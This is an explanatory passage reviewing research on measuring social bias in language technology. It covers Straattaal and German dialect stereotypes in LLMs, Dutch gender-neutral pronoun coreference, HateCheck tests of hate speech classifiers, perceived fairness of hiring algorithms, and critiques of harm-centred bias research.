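All seven word association scores were significantly above zero, though Qwen3-30B's was tiny. Results can depend heavily on the choice of task. Gemma-3-12B, for example, assigned words stereotypically but rated the two varieties about the same.

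A biased model can still get a low score. Van der Wal and colleagues warn that a less capable model may score near zero because it answers more or less at random. Oldenhof and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding models that could define fewer than 15% of the Straattaal words in a preliminary test, where even GPT-5.1 defined only 36%. They also repeated the analysis using only the Straattaal words that each model could define. The scores fell slightly, though they should have risen if ignorance had been hiding stronger associations. The models may have sorted some words by how un-Dutch they looked, without knowing what they meant.

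### People take the word association test

*Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) describes implicit bias as "unconscious and automatic". Oldenhof and colleagues consider such terms vague when applied to LLMs. They distinguish indirect measures, which do not ask about an attitude directly, from implicit measures, which capture automatic processing. The word association test is indirect by design, and they gave it to people to find out whether it is also implicit.

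Forty native Dutch speakers took a shorter form of the test, with six Straattaal words and their Standard Dutch equivalents. Each person completed four versions, which used either male or female names and either included or omitted labels for the language varieties and social groups, and then did the rating task. The mean score was 0.84, and the labels did not affect it. In 100 of the 160 completed tests, participants assigned every Straattaal word to the name associated with a migration background and every Standard Dutch word to the other name.

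The researchers infer that participants probably recognised the two varieties and deliberately applied one rule to the whole list. They conclude that the test is mainly an indirect measure of explicit attitudes. The labels had no effect, which fits this explanation, since labels add little if people have already worked out the categories.

The evidence for deliberate sorting is indirect. The study does not report how quickly people answered or how they made their choices. The six words were also easy to recognise as Straattaal, so someone with a strong automatic association for each word could have produced the same perfect split. If the test measures explicit attitudes, its scores should correlate with the explicit ratings, but the study found no significant correlation. This is weak evidence either way, because so many people had the maximum score that there was little variation to correlate.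 Regardless of how participants reached their answers, the test gives people time to think, and nobody has shown that it captures automatic associations.

### Comparing attitudes in people and models

Oldenhof and colleagues also compared how closely the two kinds of measure were related in people and in LLMs. In people, the correlation between the IAT and the explicit rating of migration background was 0.19, which was not significant at the 5% level. In LLMs, the correlation between the word association test and the same rating was 0.58 when the prompts did not name the varieties or groups. The paper gives two conflicting figures for prompts that did name them.

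One explanation the authors offer is that people's automatic and deliberate responses are partly separate, whereas an LLM draws on the same learned associations in both tasks. This is plausible, but the two correlations come from data too different to settle it. The human correlation is based on 83 individuals, most of whom had a strong association. The LLM correlation is based on seven models under three instructions, or about 21 data points. The models ranged from almost no association to a very strong one, and telling them to answer as a Straattaal user tended to lower both scores, which would itself increase the correlation. The human correlation also uses scores from the IAT, not the word association test.

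The rating task allows a closer comparison between people and models, but the result depends on whether the researchers correlate the ratings themselves or the differences between the ratings of Straattaal and Standard Dutch. Across attributes, the correlations between human and LLM ratings of the two varieties ranged from 0.37 to 0.94, depending on the model. The correlations for the differences ranged from -0.54 to 0.71.

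Nguyen and Rosseel (2025), in *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, found a similar gap. They showed 217 people from the United Kingdom pairs of short tweets that differed in the spelling of one word, such as *tomorrow* and *2morrow*. Participants rated how formal each tweet was and how careful its writer seemed, and guessed the writer's age. The researchers then gave 12 LLMs the same tweets with almost the same instructions. GPT-5's average ratings correlated at 0.85 with the human averages, but the correlation fell to 0.52 when the researchers compared how much each unconventional spelling changed the ratings.

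A simple baseline shows why the first figure is weak evidence of human-like perception. Nguyen and Rosseel rated every conventional tweet 99 or 100 and every unconventional tweet 0 or 1. These ratings contained no information about the kind of spelling change, yet their correlation with the human ratings was 0.72, compared with -0.06 for the rating differences. They also replaced the unconventional spellings with made-up words. GPT-5's correlation was still 0.80 for the ratings, but it disappeared for the differences.

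GPT-5's correlation of 0.52 for the differences therefore suggests some sensitivity to particular spellings. Like people's ratings, its ratings linked typing errors more to carelessness than to informality, but they exaggerated the effect. Swapping two letters lowered the carefulness rating by 50 points among people and by 72 points for GPT-5.

The ratings also had different distributions. GPT-5's formality and carefulness ratings were mostly multiples of five, and they differed more between conventional and unconventional spellings than people's did. The standard deviation of its formality ratings for a given tweet averaged 6.7, compared with 17.4 for people. Some of these differences come from the method, since people used a slider while the models had to give a number, and asking one model 20 times is not the same as asking 20 people. But a researcher who used GPT-5 in place of participants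 would still underestimate how much readers disagree.

The spelling study covers only 70 pairs of tweets and three attributes, in a language that LLMs know well. The Straattaal study covers only one variety and seven models from 2025, and the human and LLM versions of its word association test used different numbers of words.

### The case for the word association test

Bai and colleagues developed the test because existing bias tests no longer found much bias in leading models. GPT-4 correctly answered that there was not enough information on 98% of a set of ambiguous questions. But when asked to assign pleasant and unpleasant words to *white* or *black*, it gave all eight pleasant words to *white* and all eight unpleasant words to *black*. Across eight models and 21 stereotypes, they found bias on 19. The test needs only the model's answers, so outsiders can use it on commercial models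 whose internal representations they cannot examine. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that training a model to follow human values can increase its implicit bias even though it appears unbiased on explicit tests.

None of this requires the associations to be automatic in the human sense. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, Bai and colleagues cautioned against comparing the test's scores directly with IAT scores, and wrote that indirect measurement does not reveal whether a mind or a model is conscious of anything. They called the test "LLM Implicit Bias" in that version and gave it a more neutral name in the published one. Their disagreement with Oldenhof and colleagues is therefore smaller than the word "implicit" suggests.

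Their stronger argument is that the scores are related to decisions. They had GPT-4 write short profiles of two people, such as a couple named Julia and Ben, and then decide who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. The earlier version reports that a one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. Association scores predicted these decisions better than an embedding-based measure.

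This is useful evidence of predictive validity, but GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt. After pairing Julia with wedding words, it may have made its decision consistent with that pairing. GPT-4 was less biased when the researchers asked about one person at a time than when it had to divide two roles between two people. Bui and colleagues later used the same kind of association test for German dialects and studied simulated hiring decisions as well.

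### Checks from psychometrics

Van der Wal and colleagues propose several checks that could make such tests easier to interpret. One is to give people the same task as the models, which Oldenhof and colleagues did with the word association test. Another is to measure a model's general ability alongside its bias, so that a model that is bad at the task is not mistaken for a fair one. They also recommend comparing tests that differ in both method and subject, because tests with the same format can give similar scores whatever their subject, as Desai and colleagues found when they compared benchmarks.

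Researchers can also compare bias scores with data from outside NLP. Van der Wal and colleagues cite work by Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang (2022), among others, that uses the share of women and men in each occupation. These figures are easy to obtain but measure stereotypes imperfectly, because people can think of a job as male even if more women do it. There are also doubts about the validity of the IAT, another common point of comparison.

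These proposals are now part of a larger field. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that applies psychological tests and measurement principles to LLMs. Adapting these tests and principles involves choices with no obvious answer. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that researchers must first decide what corresponds to the person taking the test, which could be the original language model or a version trained for a particular job. A score that is valid for one may not be valid for the other.

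## Whether scores reflect harm to the people affected

A bias measure can be reliable and valid without showing whether anyone is worse off. Evidence of harm varies in strength. A study may show that a system fails at a task more often for one group, that a model makes biased choices in invented situations, or that a system in actual use deprived someone of a job or service. Nguyen and co-authors have mostly measured task failures, and in one study they asked people to judge hypothetical hiring algorithms. Other researchers have simulated decisions with LLMs.

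### Pronouns and the overall score

Coreference resolution means working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. For example, a program that collects facts about a musician must connect a later *they* to the musician's name. In *Transforming Dutch*, Van Boven, Du and Nguyen (2024) tested how well a Dutch system handles *hen* and *die*, two gender-neutral pronouns that non-binary people increasingly use. *Hen* won a 2016 vote among 500 members of the Dutch transgender community.

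The team used a collection of 861 Dutch documents in which 79% of the third-person pronouns were masculine and none were gender-neutral. They trained the system on 625 of these documents. For the test, they made four versions of a separate set of documents from the collection, using *hij* (he), *zij* (she), or the gender-neutral *hen* or *die* throughout. They also replaced names with codes and gendered nouns with neutral ones, so that a word like *father* would not clash with *her*.

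They first scored the system with LEA, which weights each person or thing by its number of mentions and checks how many of the links between those mentions are correct. The paper's example is a short scene in which Raven asks a roommate, Thorn, a question, and Thorn's answer mentions Tobi. Raven has four mentions (the name twice, *they* and *their*), which form six pairs. Thorn has three mentions and Tobi one. Suppose the system gets everything right except that it misses *they*. It then finds only three of Raven's six pairs, and its recall, the weighted share of correct links that it found, is

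$$\frac{4 \times \frac{3}{6} + 3 \times 1 + 1 \times 1}{8} = \frac{6}{8}$$

All the links the system made are correct, so its precision is 1. F1, which combines precision and recall, is 6/7, or about 0.86. That score looks good even though the system missed one of the two third-person pronouns in the text.

The pronoun score counts those pronouns directly:

$$\text{pronoun score} = \frac{\text{number of pronouns } p \text{ with } |G(p) \cap S(p)| \geq 1}{\text{number of pronouns}} \times 100\%$$

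Here *G*(*p*) is the set of earlier mentions that refer to the same person as the pronoun *p*, and *S*(*p*) is the set that the system linked to *p*. Only third-person singular pronouns count. For *they*, the correct set contains *Raven*, but the system linked it to nothing. For *their*, the correct set contains *Raven* and *they*, and the system linked it to *Raven*. One of the two pronouns has a correct link, so the score is 50%.

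The same contrast appeared in the real test, where the figures are averages over five training runs.

| Pronoun | F1 | Pronoun score |
|---|---:|---:|
| *hij* (masculine) | 51.3 | 88.4% |
| *zij* (feminine) | 50.8 | 86.7% |
| *hen* (gender-neutral) | 49.1 | 75.9% |
| *die* (gender-neutral) | 48.4 | 57.5% |

F1 was only 2.2 points lower for *hen* and 2.9 points lower for *die* than for *hij*, while the pronoun score was 12.5 and 30.9 percentage points lower. Third-person singular pronouns make up less than 2% of the words in the corpus, and F1 also covers names and noun phrases, so even a serious failure on pronouns hardly affects F1. Scores may have been lowest for *die* because it has other common uses in Dutch, such as *that* and *who*.

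The pronoun score is deliberately lenient. A pronoun needs only one correct link to count as right, because a stricter rule would also penalise *their* for the missed *they*. The score also ignores false links, so a system that treated every mention in a document as the same person would get nearly every pronoun right. Van Boven and colleagues therefore use it alongside F1, which penalises false links.

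They then continued training the system on its 625 training documents, replacing the pronouns with *hen* in half and *die* in the other half. This nearly closed the gap, raising the pronoun score to 90.2% for *hen* and 89.6% for *die*, compared with 90.5% for *hij*. F1 on the original test documents fell by only 0.58 points. Training on just seven altered documents raised the score for *die* by 12.7 points. Another method, which replaced pronouns in the training text with grammatical labels, did not help.

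The retrained system still linked only 53% of pronouns it had never seen, such as *vij* and *zem*. Training on each new pronoun separately worked much better, and 15 documents raised the average score from 49.7% to 84.5%. A developer can therefore add a pronoun with little training data, but has to know that people use it.

All of this concerns failure at a task. The authors warn that such failures can erase non-binary people from applications that rely on coreference resolution, but they did not test any such application. They examined one system, on documents originally written with *he* and *she*, and did not involve non-binary people in the design or evaluation. They acknowledge that the improvement may not carry over to how non-binary people write.

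### What hate speech classifiers missed

Averages cause similar problems in hate speech detection. Researchers usually test a classifier on labelled posts kept out of its training data. If the training and test posts share the same gaps, the classifier can do well by learning crude rules, such as treating every slur as hateful. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), which Nguyen co-authored, contains 29 separate tests designed to expose such rules. Eighteen use hateful posts of a particular kind, and 11 use harmless posts that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants," the counterpart of "I hate immigrants."

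For HateCheck, the team drew up 59 candidate tests from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American NGOs that work on online hate. Most of these employees had been targets of hate themselves. Several worried that moderation systems flagged people who quoted hateful posts to condemn them, and HateCheck includes two tests of such counter speech.

The final set has 3,728 cases. Most come from templates that the team filled with the names of seven groups, so that posts from the same template differ only in the group named. The researchers tested two versions of BERT, which they had trained on tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues and by Founta and colleagues, and two commercial products, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of posts each system classified correctly.

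| Posts | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All hateful posts | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless posts | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group they insult | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter speech that quotes hate | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
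| Template posts about women | 34.9 | 52.3 | 80.5 | 23.0 |
| Template posts about disabled people | 71.0 | 37.1 | 79.8 | 23.0 |

SiftNinja did well on harmless posts because it classified almost everything as harmless. The other three models often mistook condemnation of hate for hate. The two BERT models had nearly equal F1 scores on their own held-out tweets, 70.8 and 70.3, but did worst on posts about different groups. The first classified only 35% of the posts about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for every other group. The second did worst on posts about disabled people. The two models share an architecture, so their training data probably explains much of the difference.

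Perspective misclassified most reclaimed slurs, though it was about 80% accurate for all seven groups and would look fair if only the groups were compared. The people who reclaim slurs belong to the groups those slurs target, so a platform that removed posts based on these labels would silence some of the people it meant to protect. The study did not examine what platforms actually removed.

The team tested Perspective in December 2020 and SiftNinja in January 2021, so the results do not describe current LLMs. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) later extended the method to ten languages, and *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) applied the multilingual version to a chatbot. A good score from a newer system would still be limited evidence because, as Röttger and colleagues point out, passing a test shows only that a model lacks one particular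 weakness.

HateCheck also depends on every post having one correct label. Its annotators agreed almost perfectly, partly because the team had left out the difficult cases. They dropped humour, which one interviewee called "a value judgment thing," and discarded posts if fewer than four of five annotators agreed with the intended label. Some labels follow from HateCheck's definition of hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group. "Death to all capitalists" is labelled non-hateful because capitalists are not such a group, but a platform could reasonably have a different rule. On less clear-cut posts, low accuracy may partly reflect people's disagreement about what is hateful.

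### Formal and perceived fairness

Equal accuracy across groups is one of many formal definitions of fairness, and people may not accept a system that satisfies it. Juijn, Stoimenova and colleagues, with Nguyen as last author, studied whether people see hiring algorithms as fair in *Perceived Algorithmic Fairness using Organizational Justice Theory* (AIES 2023).

Organizational justice theory comes from research on workplaces and divides fairness into three components. Distributive justice concerns the outcome, and procedural justice concerns how the decision was made. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) describes the third, interactional justice, as whether people were treated fairly and fairly represented. Juijn and colleagues showed crowdworkers several hypothetical recruitment algorithms and gave different groups different information about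 them. Participants judged the algorithms fairer when they learned about the decision process as well as the outcome, even when the process used gender as a main feature.

The participants also preferred equal false negative rates to equal selection rates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are suitable. An algorithm that picks 45 suitable men and 30 suitable women wrongly rejects a quarter of the suitable applicants in each group, so the false negative rates are equal, but it selects 45% of the men and 30% of the women. If it selected 40 from each group, the selection rates would be equal, but it could accept every suitable woman while rejecting a third of the suitable men. In a thesis of the same title, Juijn (2023) also reports that differences between groups in either rate lowered perceived fairness.

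Formal and perceived fairness are therefore related, but a developer cannot substitute one for the other. A company could improve people's opinion of a discriminatory algorithm by explaining it, without changing any of its decisions. Crowdworkers with nothing at stake may also judge differently from applicants rejected by an algorithm. The study measured opinions, which matter for trust but do not show who was harmed.

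### From associations to decisions

Researchers often measure associations because they expect those associations to affect what a system does. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2021), whose work Du and colleagues cite in their reliability study, tested this in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They compared bias in word embeddings (intrinsic) with bias in systems that used those embeddings (extrinsic), across hundreds of trained models. They found no correlation that held across tasks and languages, and urged researchers to concentrate on extrinsic measures.

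Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) reached a similar conclusion about language models in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*. They found that association scores did not correlate with how equally the models performed for different groups. They argue that this should not be surprising, because the two properties can be independent. For example, a model may strongly associate nursing with women and still classify film reviews by men and women equally well.

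Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found that stereotypes did appear in simulated decisions. They gave ten LLMs descriptions of two writers, one who used standard German and one who used one of seven dialects, such as Bavarian. Some prompts named the dialect, and others contained matching passages from Wikipedia articles in dialect and standard German. In the association task, the model assigned adjectives such as *scholarly* and *illiterate* to the writers, much as in the word association test for Straattaal. In the decision task, it wrote a short profile of each writer and then recommended, for instance, which writer should visit a job fair stall hiring psychiatrists and which should visit a stall hiring farmworkers.

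Decision scores run from -1 to 1, and a score of 0.5 means 75% of decisions followed the stereotype. When the prompt named the dialect, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.93 on the trait *uneducated*, so it gave the dialect speaker the less educated role in more than 96% of cases. Across ten models, six traits and two kinds of prompt, the team found significant bias in 113 of the 120 combinations in the association task and 117 of 120 in the decision task. Larger models usually showed stronger bias than smaller ones from the same family.

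When the researchers gave the models standard German with random errors in place of dialect, the association bias was generally weaker, so unusual spelling alone does not explain the bias. Naming the dialect usually produced more bias than presenting text written in it, the opposite of what earlier studies had found for race and gender. A developer who tested only for hidden bias would therefore miss the bias that naming the dialect produces.

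These findings do not directly contradict the two earlier studies. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Cabello and their colleagues asked whether models with higher association scores also treat groups less equally. Bui and colleagues show that most models have significant bias in both tasks, which could be true even if the most biased model in one task were the least biased in the other. For the trait *friendly*, an association score would often have predicted the wrong direction of bias. People tend to see German dialect speakers as friendly, and the models followed this stereotype in the decision task, but nine of the 14 significant results in the association task linked dialect speakers to unfriendliness.

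The two tasks are also more alike than an embedding and a finished application are. The same LLM performs both after reading the same descriptions, whereas a system that uses embeddings is trained further on its task. In the decision task, the model has to divide two roles between two people, knowing almost nothing about them except how they write. A recruiter would normally have a CV. The example about jobs is also career advice, not a hiring decision. Bui and colleagues cite research showing that German dialect speakers earn less and are at a disadvantage in personnel selection. Their experiment shows how an LLM could contribute to this discrimination but does not measure any such effect.

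More recently, researchers have tried to make test input more like what people write. In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) point out that most bias tests use fluent English, although most English speakers are not native speakers. They added typical learner errors to three existing tests and ran them on five open-weight models. One of the tests, WinoBias, measures how accurately a model identifies which of two people a pronoun refers to, and compares sentences that fit gender stereotypes with sentences that do not. With errors in about 20% of the words, the accuracy gap grew by 2.6 to 4.4 percentage points in all five models. Real learner texts typically have error rates between 10% and 20%.

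In a simulated decision test, the errors had a less consistent effect, and the direction of the bias was different. All five models favoured women over men when the text had no errors, and four did so more strongly at the 20% error level. Saying that errors "increase bias" can therefore mean either that models rely more on stereotypes about women or that they favour women more, and these affect different people. The study gives reason to suspect that standard tests underestimate the bias that learners of English encounter, but its errors were artificial and it did not observe learners using the models.

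### Action and injustice

A score that cannot establish harm may still help someone decide what to do. Delobelle, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Metrics for What, Metrics for Whom*, call this actionability, the degree to which a measure's results enable informed action. They argue that the creators of a measure should explain which bias it covers, when to use it, what the ideal result is and how reliable it is. They reviewed 146 NLP papers that proposed bias measures and, for a quarter of them, could not determine which bias the paper meant to measure. Almost half did not mention an intended use. One paper warned that recruitment software might downgrade women's CVs, but its measure examined stereotypes rather than what happened to applicants.

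Delobelle and colleagues' main example is a recruitment system that Amazon began developing in 2014. The company found that the system ranked women lower, partly because it penalised CVs that contained the word *women's*. Amazon tried to remove the effect of such terms, then disbanded the team and kept a much reduced version for simple jobs such as deleting duplicate profiles. This case comes closer to observed harm than the experiments do, because it concerns a company's own recruitment. However, Delobelle and colleagues do not know exactly how Amazon measured the bias, and they do not establish how many women lost a job because of it. Applicants and regulators could not act on the results while Amazon kept them private.

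The pronoun score is more actionable than F1 alone because it shows whose pronouns the system misses and how often, and a developer can use it to check whether retraining has worked. But judging measures by actionability can favour problems that developers know how to fix.

Schulz, Lanzing and Martinez Brenner (2025), in *Moving beyond harm*, object to this preference for technical solutions. They examined a random sample of 50 NLP papers on discrimination from 2022. "Harm" and "bias" dominated the vocabulary, only 22 papers tried to explain their ethical claims, and all but one had a technical solution or a bias measurement as their main contribution. They argue that harm is the wrong central concept because it is neither sufficient nor necessary for discrimination. It is not sufficient because a lawful punishment can harm someone without wronging them. To show that it is not necessary,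 they cite Kenyan workers who earned about two dollars an hour for removing toxic content from ChatGPT's output. Even if the pay was good by local standards and the work did no psychological damage, Schulz et al. consider the arrangement unjust because it grew out of colonial exploitation.

The second half of the argument depends on what counts as harm. If workers are harmed whenever they get less than they are owed, the arrangement harms them, and the example no longer shows injustice without harm. This objection does not affect the more practical point that tests of a system's output cannot detect unfairness in how a company produces the system or in who decides what it should do. Schulz and colleagues want researchers to keep harm as one reason why discrimination is wrong but to make injustice the main concept. They accept that people also disagree about what justice requires.

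On that view, retraining the Dutch coreference system solves only part of the problem. The system can learn *hen* from a few documents, but improving its pronoun score does not give non-binary people a say in which errors matter most. Van Boven and colleagues also consider the active involvement of non-binary people essential to further work.
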